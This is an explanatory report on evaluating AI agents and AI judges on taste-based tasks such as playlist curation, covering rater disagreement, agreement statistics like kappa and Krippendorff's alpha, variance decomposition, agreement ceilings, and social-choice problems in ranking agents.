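# Evaluating AI Agents on Taste-Based Tasks That Lack Ground Truth

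## Taste-based tasks and the sources of disagreement

A taste-based task is one whose result people judge good or bad, with no independent fact that settles who is right. Examples include choosing music for a room, editing prose, laying out a page and picking a research direction. In this report, an AI agent is a system built on a language model that works through a job in many steps and chooses its own next action. Agents now perform all of these tasks. A programmer can check code by running a test, but a playlist or a page layout can be evaluated only by human judgment, and competent people judge differently.

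Difficulty alone does not make a task taste-based. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes an exercise in which PhD-level specialists checked factual claims in AI-written research reports. Working unaided, they were right on 60.8% of a hidden set of claims whose answers the organisers already knew. Over four further rounds, a model challenged the recorded answers with evidence and the specialists ruled on each challenge, which raised accuracy on the hidden claims to 90.9%. More work could correct the specialists' mistakes because the claims had correct answers. A playlist has no correct answer, so there is no way to compute its accuracy.

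### A playlist and four curators

In this invented example, an agent receives the brief "two hours of music for a small restaurant". It searches a catalogue and returns thirty songs in a fixed order. This is curation, which means choosing and ordering items from a larger stock for a purpose or an audience. Four professional curators mark the playlist out of ten: Anna gives it 8, Ben 5, Chiara 7 and David 3. The mean of 5.75 is of little use to the restaurant.

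The reasons behind the marks are more useful. When Anna hears the playlist again a month later, she has forgotten her mark and gives it 5. Ben pictured a lunch service and would have given 8 for a dinner. Chiara and David both pictured dinner, and each repeat their original mark a month later. Chiara likes songs that guests half recognise, while David thinks a familiar song pulls people out of their conversation. The marks therefore differ because Anna is inconsistent, the question was unclear, and Chiara and David have a stable difference of taste. Nobody could separate these causes using the four marks alone.

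Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give these sources a statistical form, which they adapt from survey research and the theory of mental tests. Slightly simplified, the mark Y that person i gives item j on occasion t is a sum:

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the value people share for item j, and δᵢⱼ is the lasting gap between that value and person i's own view of the item (Chiara and David). The term βⱼ is the effect of the item's ambiguity or difficulty (Ben's lunch). The term ρᵢ is person i's habit across all items, such as marking everything low, and σᵢⱼₜ is momentary noise (Anna).

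Shorter sessions, a random order of items and averaging repeated judgments all reduce momentary noise. An unclear question needs more detail, such as "dinner service, mixed ages, quiet enough to talk over". Asking raters for their reasons also helps, because the reasons show whether a rater misunderstood the item or read it in another defensible way. Neither remedy removes a stable difference of taste, and a hundred more marks from Chiara and David would only measure their difference more exactly. In that case, it helps to recruit people of varied taste, keep each person's marks separate and report how opinion divides. The wrong remedy can also do harm. A stricter brief that asks for familiar songs would bring David's marks up to Chiara's, but only by settling their disagreement in her favour.

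Most measurements of these components come from the labelling of text, which is less a matter of taste than music is. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, took 200 disputed items from four such tasks and had the same people label them twice, two weeks apart. The sixteen people who finished both rounds repeated their own labels 74% of the time and matched one another's 67% of the time. A study that compared people only with each other would have missed how much of the variation sits inside each person. (Ordinary, undisputed text would presumably give higher figures.)

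These two kinds of agreement suggest a way to sort disputes. If people disagree with each other but each gives the same answer when asked again, they probably differ in taste. If their own answers also change, the item is probably unclear or they are not paying attention. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed this scheme. It is a sensible guess, but their test did not confirm it. Two researchers labelled each item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed with each other (kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance, ranged from 0.02 to 0.47), and their labels were not significantly related to either kind of agreement.

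Chew and colleagues found that stable differences between annotators played a large role in one dataset. Four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another and, two months later, reviewed their own and each other's explanations blind. Errors clustered on particular items when judged against the consensus label. When judged against what each annotator still endorsed on review, they varied little by item (a standard deviation of 0.05 on the statistical model's scale) and much more by annotator (1.19). A study of four annotators and one task cannot establish whether the same is true in other fields, and uneven expertise could produce much the same pattern as real differences of opinion.

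Preferences between AI answers are closer to taste. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a count from two datasets of such preferences, in which over 30% of the examples drew disagreement and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those. Experts' disagreements also have mixed causes. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports that when AI safety researchers discussed research proposals they had disagreed on, some of the disagreements were real disputes about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the text.

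### Judging work and producing it

The agent has to find a playlist among all those the catalogue allows, which is a different task from the curators' job of judging an existing one. A person can recognise a good playlist without being able to build it, but tests of "taste" often treat the two as one ability.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, measured this difference for short fiction. A language model wrote N stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and picked the story that won most often. The model has a "generation-verification gap" if the picked story is, on average, better than a single story it writes. The gap appeared at N = 2 and grew with N, and it was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, judged the quality of the stories, so the result does not show whether human readers would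 also prefer the picked ones.

Older evidence suggests the opposite. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) found that the models of its day were regularly better than people at producing text and images but worse at telling such outputs apart. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked fifteen models by the quality of their answers and again by how well their verdicts matched those of GPT-4o. The two rankings correlated at 0.97 on hard technical instructions and at 0.84 on more open-ended ones. These correlations are compatible with a gap within each model, since a model can rank high at both and still judge better than it writes. Another reason for caution is that Liu and colleagues dropped every comparison on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, which was more than half of them. This probably removed the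 close calls, where taste matters most.

Some existing tests score a model's judgement of finished work and others score the work it produces, and a good result on one kind is weak evidence about the other. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, show a model two posters or two book covers and ask which is better. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DesignTaste*, give image generators a brief derived from an award-winning design and score the results. All six generators scored below the award winners on originality, though on posters all six scored above them on visual organisation. Tests of research taste divide in the same way. *IdeaTaste* (2026) scores the proposals a model writes by how closely they match what a field went on to publish, while Baig and colleagues score a model's verdicts on existing proposals.

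### Scores, comparisons and gold labels

A rater can score each item or make pairwise comparisons, which record only which of two items is better. Scores carry more information because they show how far apart two playlists are and whether both are poor, and they allow comparison between playlists that no one person heard together. But they depend on raters using the scale in the same way. If David marks everything two points low, comparing his scores with Chiara's is misleading, while his pairwise comparisons are unaffected because both playlists lose the same two points. Pairwise comparisons require more judgments, since ten playlists make 45 pairs. Turning the results into a ranking also takes a further step, such as fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which infers a strength for each item from its wins and losses.

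The choice of format changes results for AI judges, which are models that score or compare work in place of a human rater. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), three models predicted people's preferences between research ideas with accuracies of 0.53 to 0.61 when comparing two ideas directly and 0.30 to 0.55 when scoring each idea alone. But the direct verdicts shifted when the researchers reworded the question without changing its logic. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), some AI judges gave scores close to the human average on some criteria but still failed to preserve people's preferences between proposals.

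Any such test needs a gold label, the answer it treats as correct. In a taste-based task the gold label always comes from human judgments, such as a majority vote of three experts, so disagreement among the experts also limits the score a system can expect. Many tests give their raters a rubric, a written list of criteria. This makes the question clearer, but somebody has to weight the criteria, and the weights can change the result. In DesignTaste, originality counts for 30% of the total, and one generator, ArtArk, beats the award winners on average. If originality counted for more than about 43%, ArtArk would lose to them on posters. A single AI judge gave all the scores, and ArtArk shares its name with the account that hosts the paper's code. Gold labels are also used in training. Engineers train a reward model on human judgments to output a score, then use that score to select outputs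 or to train another system.

The usefulness of a score depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when repeated; test theory defines it as the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences. Validity is how well the measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it. A score can be perfectly repeatable without being valid. In a pilot test by Wu and colleagues, the experts' preferred item came first in almost every pair, so a program that always picks the first item would score 0.956 on every repetition without judging design at all. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures an AI judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

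### Error, expertise or information

Suppose the restaurant's owner wants to act on the four marks. One approach is to treat disagreement as error and average the marks to reduce it. If raters' errors are independent, the average of n marks has one nth of the error variance of a single mark. Averaging is the right way to handle Anna's wavering, but averaging Chiara's and David's marks gives a 5, an opinion that neither of them holds.

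Another approach counts only the judgments of qualified people. The classic argument for it comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume partly accepts the saying that disputes about taste are pointless, because a feeling of pleasure refers to nothing beyond itself and so everyone's feeling is right. But he observes that people find this plausible only when two works are close in quality, and would think it absurd to rank the minor poet Ogilby level with Milton. He concludes that human nature makes certain qualities pleasing, and that most people miss some of them because of a defect in themselves. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects leather and the other iron, and the company laughs at both until somebody empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong.

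For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, who have sound sense, a delicate perception like that of the wine tasters, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. He acknowledges the difficulty of telling such critics from pretenders, but replies that these are "questions of fact, not of sentiment", and so open to evidence. The dispute is then about the curators rather than the playlist, which helps because a researcher can check whether a curator notices small differences or repeats a verdict. But a playlist has nothing like the key at the bottom of the barrel that proved the wine tasters right. Hume instead offers established models of good work and the test of time. Homer has been admired for two thousand years, but a playlist for Friday's dinner has to be judged much sooner.

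Hume's argument also has a limit, because he allows that temperament and the customs of an age or country produce differences that are "entirely blameless on both sides". A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty and Horace at forty, and no standard decides between these preferences. It is hard to say how much room this leaves for a single standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* notes that Hume's old terminology can be read in conflicting ways.

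The third approach keeps disagreement as information. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be valid. *TIGER* (2026) applies this approach to research ideas, keeping each researcher's ratings separate and learning a reward model from one researcher's ratings at a time. However, keeping all variation would also preserve Anna's lapses and the effect of Ben's lunch on his ratings. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) therefore handles variation according to the task. It treats mistakes and vague guidelines as noise to fix, and differences that come from people's beliefs and experience as signal to record. Recording those differences doesn't remove the need to choose between Chiara's and David's preferences when a restaurant has only one set of loudspeakers.

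### What an agent adds

An agent makes many choices before anyone sees a result. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected points in software and machine-learning work where an agent had two options and one turned out better, then asked models to choose without seeing the outcome. Across eleven models, accuracy on these choices correlated at 0.63 with success on a separate test of whole software tasks, which leaves about 60% of the variation between models unexplained. These tasks have measurable outcomes, so they are not strictly taste-based, but taste-based tasks have the same structure. If an agent compiling a list of recordings decides in its first minute to search for jazz, it will make every later choice among jazz recordings, and a score for the finished list will not show where it went wrong.

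An agent's output also varies between runs. The same brief, given twice, can produce two different playlists, so curators who hear only one have judged a run rather than the agent. An agent, like a curator, can have a settled taste that others don't share, or no settled taste at all. Trehan and Chopra (2026) deal with a similar problem in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, where models choose research directions. They report stable divergence from the human authors' choices separately from unstable choices.

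Finally, the product is often a set, and its quality depends on how the items fit together as well as on each item. Thirty songs form 435 pairs, any of which may clash or be too similar, and can be played in more than 10³² orders. A song that all four curators love may be wrong after another in the same mood, while a plain instrumental may suit the second hour well. Hume asked critics to consider all the parts of a work together, compare them, and judge the whole by its purpose. For the playlist, that means hearing the songs in order, at dining-room volume, with the guests in mind.

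## How statistics measure agreement between raters

Suppose Chiara and David each go through 100 tracks for the restaurant and accept or reject every one. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is percent agreement, the share of tracks on which their verdicts match. Its weakness is that two curators who accept nearly everything will agree on most tracks even if neither of them listens. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

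κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement the two raters would reach if each accepted items at their usual rate but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

The table shows their verdicts on two batches of tracks. One batch is mixed, and someone has already removed most of the unsuitable tracks from the other.

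| | Mixed batch | Screened batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 45 | 68 |
| Both reject | 25 | 2 |
| Only Chiara accepts | 15 | 15 |
| Only David accepts | 15 | 15 |
| Percent agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 52% | 71.8% |
| Kappa | 0.375 | −0.06 |

In the mixed batch, each curator accepts 60 tracks and rejects 40, so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and kappa is 0.18/0.48 = 0.375. In the screened batch, each curator accepts 83 tracks and rejects 17, which raises chance agreement to 0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.718. Kappa falls just below zero, even though the curators disagree on the same number of tracks in both batches.

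Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the low kappa is still informative. Each curator rejects 17 tracks in the screened batch. If they chose those tracks at random, they would be expected to have about three rejections in common, and they have two. The 70% agreement therefore comes from both curators accepting most tracks, and there is no sign that they agree on what makes a track unsuitable. That matters if the restaurant wants one of them to do the screening alone. If it only wants to know how often switching curators would change the verdict on a track, the answer is 30% of the time in both batches.

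Lopsided categories also make kappa imprecise. By the usual large-sample approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.56 for the mixed batch and from about −0.38 to 0.26 for the screened one. Some researchers therefore add Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when one category dominates. AC1 is 0.42 for the mixed batch and 0.58 for the screened batch, so it ranks the batches in the opposite order from kappa. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports a real case in which three annotators gave each test item one of two labels. All three agreed on 84% of the items, and pairs of annotators agreed on 89% on average. Yet kappa was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and AC1 was 0.88. Anyone who publishes only one of these figures should also include the counts.

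### More raters, missing marks and numerical scales

Cohen's kappa works for two raters. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) sorts several alternatives for larger groups by the kind of data they suit. Fleiss's kappa works for any number of raters choosing between unordered categories, provided every item receives the same number of judgments. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated when some ratings are missing, so it suits a catalogue too large for each curator to hear in full. The researcher can also choose how far apart two answers are, so that on a ten-point scale a 7 and an 8 can count as a smaller disagreement than a 7 and a 2.

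Researchers usually measure agreement on numerical scores with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from differences between the items. One version measures absolute agreement, so a rater who scores everything two points low counts as disagreeing. Another measures consistency and ignores such an offset, as an ordinary correlation does. Either version can describe a single rater or the average of a panel, and the panel's figure is higher if the raters agree at all. A published coefficient is hard to interpret unless the researchers name the version.

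Many papers label ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" and "substantial", but these conventions are not generally accepted. James cites criticism that fixed thresholds are too rigid for subjective tasks.

### Splitting the variance of a rating

An agreement coefficient does not show why raters disagree. Generalizability theory, a branch of test theory that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, goes further by dividing the variance of the ratings into parts. These resemble the terms of the equation that Chew and colleagues use. Here is an invented example in which the total variance is 1.00:

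| Source | Variance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.30 | Some tracks suit the restaurant better in everyone's view |
| Rater | 0.10 | David marks everything low |
| Stable preference of a rater for an item | 0.35 | Chiara always likes a particular half-familiar song |
| Noise | 0.25 | Anna's mark changes within a month |

Subtracting each rater's average mark removes the rater part of the variance and leaves 0.90. Two different people share only the item part (0.30), so their ratings correlate at 0.30/0.90 ≈ 0.33. One person who rates the tracks twice also has the same preferences (0.35) both times, so the two sets of ratings correlate at (0.30 + 0.35)/0.90 ≈ 0.72.

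The item part is shared taste, the stable preferences that people have in common, and the preference part is private taste, the stable preferences peculiar to one person. If everyone rates each track once, the ratings reveal only the sum of private taste and noise, which is 0.60. The correlation between people would be 0.33 whether that sum were all noise or all private taste. A second round of ratings separates the two. If the 0.60 were all noise, people would match their own earlier ratings no better than they match a stranger's, and if it were all private taste, they would repeat their ratings exactly. The variance of the difference between a person's two ratings of a track is twice the noise variance, here 0.50. This assumes that tastes have not changed between rounds and that nobody remembers their earlier ratings, since remembered ratings would look like stable taste.

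For *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) asked 95 young women, most of them psychology students, to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale twice, a week apart. Among those who followed their own taste, the variances for artworks were 0.460 for the item, 0.380 for the rater, 1.342 for private taste and 0.653 for noise. From these, the calculation above predicts a correlation of 0.19 between different people's ratings and 0.73 between one person's two sets of ratings. Leder and colleagues directly measured correlations of about 0.2 and 0.71.

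They summarised the result with the "beholder index", the share of private taste in all stable taste. It was about 75% for the artworks and 40% for the faces. The index has two versions because it is unclear whether the rater part counts as private taste. In the invented example, David may give low marks out of habit, or he may enjoy music less than the others do. Private taste makes up 54% of stable taste in the first case and 60% in the second. *Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of how people describe artworks, presents both interpretations without choosing between them.

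Leder and colleagues asked half of the women to rate the pictures as other people would, which is closer to a curator's job of pleasing the guests. For artworks, the private share fell only from 74% to 68% (by the version that ignores the rater part), presumably because people's ideas of what others like are also partly private. The noise also grew. A brief to "choose for the audience" may therefore remove less disagreement than its writer hopes.

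All these shares depend on which items the researchers choose. If every track in a test is good, the item share shrinks and the private-taste share grows, even though nobody's taste has changed. Leder and colleagues therefore picked pictures that ranged from liked to disliked. An agreement figure from one set of items also does not apply to another set.

In this model, people always agree with themselves at least as well as with others, so *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* treats self-agreement (intra-rater agreement) as an upper bound on agreement between raters. Self-agreement below agreement between raters suggests a problem with the data. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) compared the two in four sets of short texts labelled for practical applications. Self-agreement was lower in only one set, which contained many poor-quality labels. Abercrombie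 and colleagues found that studies of language data hardly ever report self-agreement, though it is commonly reported in parts of medicine, so few researchers can make this check.

### An agent's runs as a further source

The item in these examples is a track or a picture. When the aim is to measure an agent, the agent takes the item's place, and the briefs, the runs and the raters all add error. Suppose several agents each answer b briefs, with r runs per brief, and the same k raters hear every playlist. Slightly simplified, the error variance of one agent's average score, relative to the other agents, is

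V = σ²(agent × brief)/b + σ²(agent × rater)/k + σ²(run)/(b·r) + σ²(rest)/(b·r·k)

The agent-by-brief term arises because an agent may be better at playlists for dinners than for weddings, and the agent-by-rater term because a curator may consistently prefer one agent's style. The run term covers differences between playlists an agent makes from the same brief. The remaining variation combines raters' reactions to individual playlists with noise.

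Only adding raters reduces the agent-by-rater term. If its variance is 0.20 and there are four raters, an error variance of 0.05 remains however many briefs are used. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks with AI judges, where the usual response to noisy results is to run more items. It measures every combination of system, item and judge three times, because the noise can't be estimated from a single measurement. For the same reason, an evaluator needs at least two playlists per brief to estimate the run term.

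Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, observe that nearly all statistical tests in AI evaluation account for variation between inputs but not between a model's answers to the same input. How much this matters probably depends on the task. When models labeled or scored text in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), most of the variance usually came from one or two factors, most often the choice of judge, and further repetitions mattered much less. An agent that makes dozens of choices in sequence has more chances to diverge from its previous run than a model that gives one score.

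### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement among raters limits a system's score. Suppose there are two possible verdicts on each track, and each rater independently gives the majority verdict with probability 0.8. Two raters agree if both give the majority verdict or both give the other one, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a system that always gives the majority verdict matches a single rater only 80% of the time. This is higher than the 68% agreement between raters because the system never departs from the majority.

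The agreement ceiling in this example is therefore 80%, not 68%. No system that gives one answer per track can do better on average, since any other answer would match fewer raters. If p is the probability of taking the majority side and A is the agreement between two raters, then A = p² + (1 − p)², which gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

This formula overstates the ceiling when some tracks divide opinion more than others. If raters are unanimous on half the tracks and split 60 to 40 on the other half, two raters agree 76% of the time. The formula then gives a ceiling of 86%, but the true ceiling is the average size of the majority, which is 80%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a looser bound under weaker assumptions. For a large panel, annotators' average accuracy against the correct label is at most the square root of their average pairwise agreement, as long as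 one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. If the majority side is taken as the correct label and agreement is 68%, the bound is 82%.

The same is true of numerical scores. With the variances above, two people's ratings correlate at 0.33, but a system that predicted the shared value of every track exactly would correlate with a single rater at √0.33 ≈ 0.58. If it also predicted that rater's private taste exactly, the correlation could reach √0.72 ≈ 0.85, with noise accounting for the remaining gap. To exceed 0.58, a system therefore needs information about the individual rater.

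Many researchers have treated human agreement as the limit on how well a model can perform. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested this idea with a simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators sorted items into two classes with some randomness, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35.

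Richie and colleagues then made the simulation harder by adding annotators who applied different thresholds, models that gave noisy answers, and models that lacked information the annotators used. The model fell short of human agreement in only 8 of 54 combinations. It lacked information in all eight and also gave noisy answers in seven. Different thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. The simulations are very simple, but Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier count of 20 real systems that had outperformed human agreement. They suspect that the belief that human agreement is a strict limit persisted partly because older models lacked information and so tended to fall short of it.

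Low agreement between raters still predicts low scores for systems, and on this basis researchers have reported ceilings for music systems' scores. But a system that reaches the level of human agreement may have room to improve, and a separate test is needed to show whether it could replace one of the raters.

### Averaging several raters

Averaging raises reliability, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the amount. If single raters correlate at r, the reliability of the mean of k raters is

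Rₖ = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters as kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between single raters. With r = 0.40, the reliability is 1.2/1.8 ≈ 0.67 for three raters and 0.87 for ten. It rises with k because averaging leaves the variance between items unchanged and divides the remaining variance by k. The formula can also be solved for k to find how many raters a chosen reliability requires. A reliability of 0.90 requires 14 raters if single raters correlate at 0.40, and 36 if they correlate at 0.20.

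Repeated ratings by one person help less than ratings by different people. With the variances in the example, the mean of four people's ratings has a reliability of 0.67 as a measure of shared taste, whereas the mean of four ratings by Chiara has a reliability of 0.42. Averaging Chiara's ratings reduces the noise but doesn't remove her private taste, which affects all of them.

A large panel can therefore produce a very reliable average from people who hardly agree. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, two people's ratings of the beauty of photographs correlated at about 0.40, while the averages of two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.976. Cronbach's alpha, another common measure of a panel's reliability, was 0.92 for ratings of the artworks of Leder and colleagues. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same value for about 47 raters, the size of each group, who correlate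 at only 0.20, so an alpha of 0.92 is not the proof of consensus that many readers would take it to be. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) criticises Cronbach's alpha for this dependence on sample size. It describes an earlier experiment on pop singing in which Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.16, although the average liking for each voice was similar in a German and an American group.

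The formula treats private taste as error, which is right if the restaurant wants to please an average guest but wrong if the playlist is for one person. In the example, even a perfect measure of shared taste would correlate with one person's stable taste at only √(0.30/0.65) ≈ 0.68, and adding raters would not raise that limit.

### More items or more raters

A fixed budget can pay for ratings of many briefs by a few raters each or of a few briefs by many raters each. If the variances are 0.20 for agent-by-brief, 0.10 for agent-by-rater, 0.10 for runs and 0.60 for residual variation, and the budget covers 240 ratings per agent with one run per brief, the formula for the error of an agent's score gives an error variance of 0.033 for four raters on 60 briefs, 0.025 for ten raters on 24 briefs, and 0.037 for 24 raters on ten briefs. The best division depends on the variances, so a small pilot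 study with repeated ratings is useful for estimating them before spending the rest of the budget.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice by simulation in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted a simulator to five sets of human labels on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. The simulator generated answers from human raters, from a model that answered just as they did, and from a slightly degraded copy of that model. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed for a significance test to detect the better model.

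The best number of raters per item depended on the measure of success. When the measure was the majority vote, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five sets, with budgets of 250 to 2,500 ratings. With many raters per item, the degraded model's majority votes were also right, so it caught up. On the fifth set, which had twelve answer categories, 100 raters per item worked best. When the measure was how the answers were spread, the best number was between 40 and 240, with budgets of only 250 to 1,000 ratings.

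Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude from this work that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. Homan and colleagues had similarly found that even five to ten numerical ratings per item were too few for many measures. The most extreme figures are poor advice, though, because a budget of 250 ratings with 240 raters per item covers only one item, and a panel that judged one playlist would learn almost nothing about the agent's others. Pandita and colleagues also did not test their recommendations on new ratings, which their laboratory could not afford to collect.

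Their simulator treated every rating as independent, but real raters carry their habits from item to item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. For majority votes on toxic comments, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500. For a measure of the spread of opinion on chatbot safety, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. Many ratings from a few people contain less information than the same number from many people, so counting them as independent makes a study's results look more certain than they are.

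*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that broad coverage worked better for predicting how a panel of raters would label the emotion in pieces of dialogue. Spreading a fixed number of labels over many items beat concentrating them on a few at all 15 budgets tested, and a second extra label on an item improved the predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. This is compatible with the earlier result because broad coverage helps produce a rough forecast for every item in a catalogue, while detecting a small difference in how opinion divides takes many opinions on each item.

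To find out which of two agents most curators prefer, an evaluator should spend money on more briefs rather than more curators once the panel is large enough to balance out individual preferences for an agent's style. At least ten curators need to hear a playlist for the evaluator to describe how they divide over it.

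## How many preferences become one ranking

A larger panel gives a more reliable average, but the panel may still have no single order of preference. Suppose three agents make playlists A, B and C for the restaurant, and three curators rank them. The curators all have the same dinner in mind, and each would repeat their own ranking a month later.

| Curator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
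| Ben | A | B | C |
| Chiara | B | C | A |
| David | C | A | B |

The panel prefers A to B (Ben and David), B to C (Ben and Chiara), and C to A (Chiara and David), each by two votes to one. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, calls this a Condorcet cycle. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent. Adding raters does not by itself remove the cycle, since 300 curators split equally among the three panelists' rankings would produce the same cycle, with each majority 200 to 100.

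A knockout contest would hide the problem. If the curators compare A with B and then the winner with C, C wins. If they start with B and C, A wins, and if they start with A and C, B wins. An evaluator who ran only two of the three comparisons would publish a result that depended on which pair came first.

Three people who ranked three playlists at random would produce a cycle one time in 18. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that even with only three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of items grows. Real rankings are less random because people share some of their taste. An odd number of curators cannot produce a cycle if the playlists lie on one scale, say from quiet to lively, and each curator likes a playlist less the further it is from their own ideal. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* lists such "single-peaked"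 preferences as one way around the impossibility results of voting theory. But playlists differ in much more than liveliness, so an evaluator should check for cycles.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
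- It returns a complete ranking with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where anyone places C.

Arrow proved that the only rule meeting all four conditions is a dictatorship, which copies one person's strict preferences whatever the others think. Majority voting on each pair fails the second condition because it can produce cycles. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) draws the usual conclusion that a rule without dictators or vetoes has to relax the fourth condition. Adding or removing a third agent can then reverse the order of the other two.

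A majority vote between two agents meets all the theorem's conditions. With more agents, many panels will still agree closely enough that every sensible rule gives the same order. Averaging marks avoids the theorem, because A's average does not depend on the marks for C, but it requires a 7 from Chiara to mean the same as a 7 from David. An evaluator can also report a cycle as a tie instead of breaking it.

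Rules that relax the fourth condition can disagree badly with one another. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and a different option wins under each of three rules. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for every rival a voter places below it, produces the order C, B, A, with 25, 24 and 20 points. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, produces A, B, C. Ranked pairs, which here breaks a cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority, produces B, C, A.

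### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, which evaluators often use to rank agents, gives each item a strength s and sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

The model assumes that each item has one strength for everyone and treats any difference between raters as chance. It also means that if A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A has to beat C by four to one, so no set of strengths can represent a cycle. When fitted to the rankings of Ben, Chiara and David, the model gives all three playlists equal strength and predicts an even split on every pair, as it would for curators who tossed coins.

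The model can also produce a misleading ranking when there is no cycle. Suppose three of five curators rank the playlists A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | Votes | Actual share | Share in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 2 | 60% for A | 42% for A |
| A against C | 3 to 2 | 60% for A | 78% for A |
| B against C | 5 to 0 | 100% for B | 82% for B |

A beats each rival, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But B has seven pairwise wins in total, compared with six for A and two for C, so the Borda count puts B first. The fitted model also puts B first and even predicts that B would beat A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with colours in place of playlists, and calls the outcome counterintuitive.

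The two methods produce the same ranking when every pair has been compared equally often. In that case, a stronger item always has more predicted wins. The best-fitting strengths make each item's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so ordering items by strength also orders them by total wins. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929.

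Comparing some pairs more often than others can change the ranking. If the evaluator collects more than twice as many votes on A against B as on each of the other pairs, and each pair's vote shares stay the same, the fitted model ranks A first. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) raises this concern about public leaderboards, which show some pairs far more often than others.

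### Choosing between A and B

B leads only because C is in the test. Without C, the panel prefers A by three votes to two. This looks like a strong argument for A, since all five curators think C is worse than B, so nobody would choose it. But including C also shows that the two curators who dislike A would take even C over it, which supports B. The Borda count uses such positions as a rough sign of how strongly people feel, but the sign depends on which other playlists are in the test.

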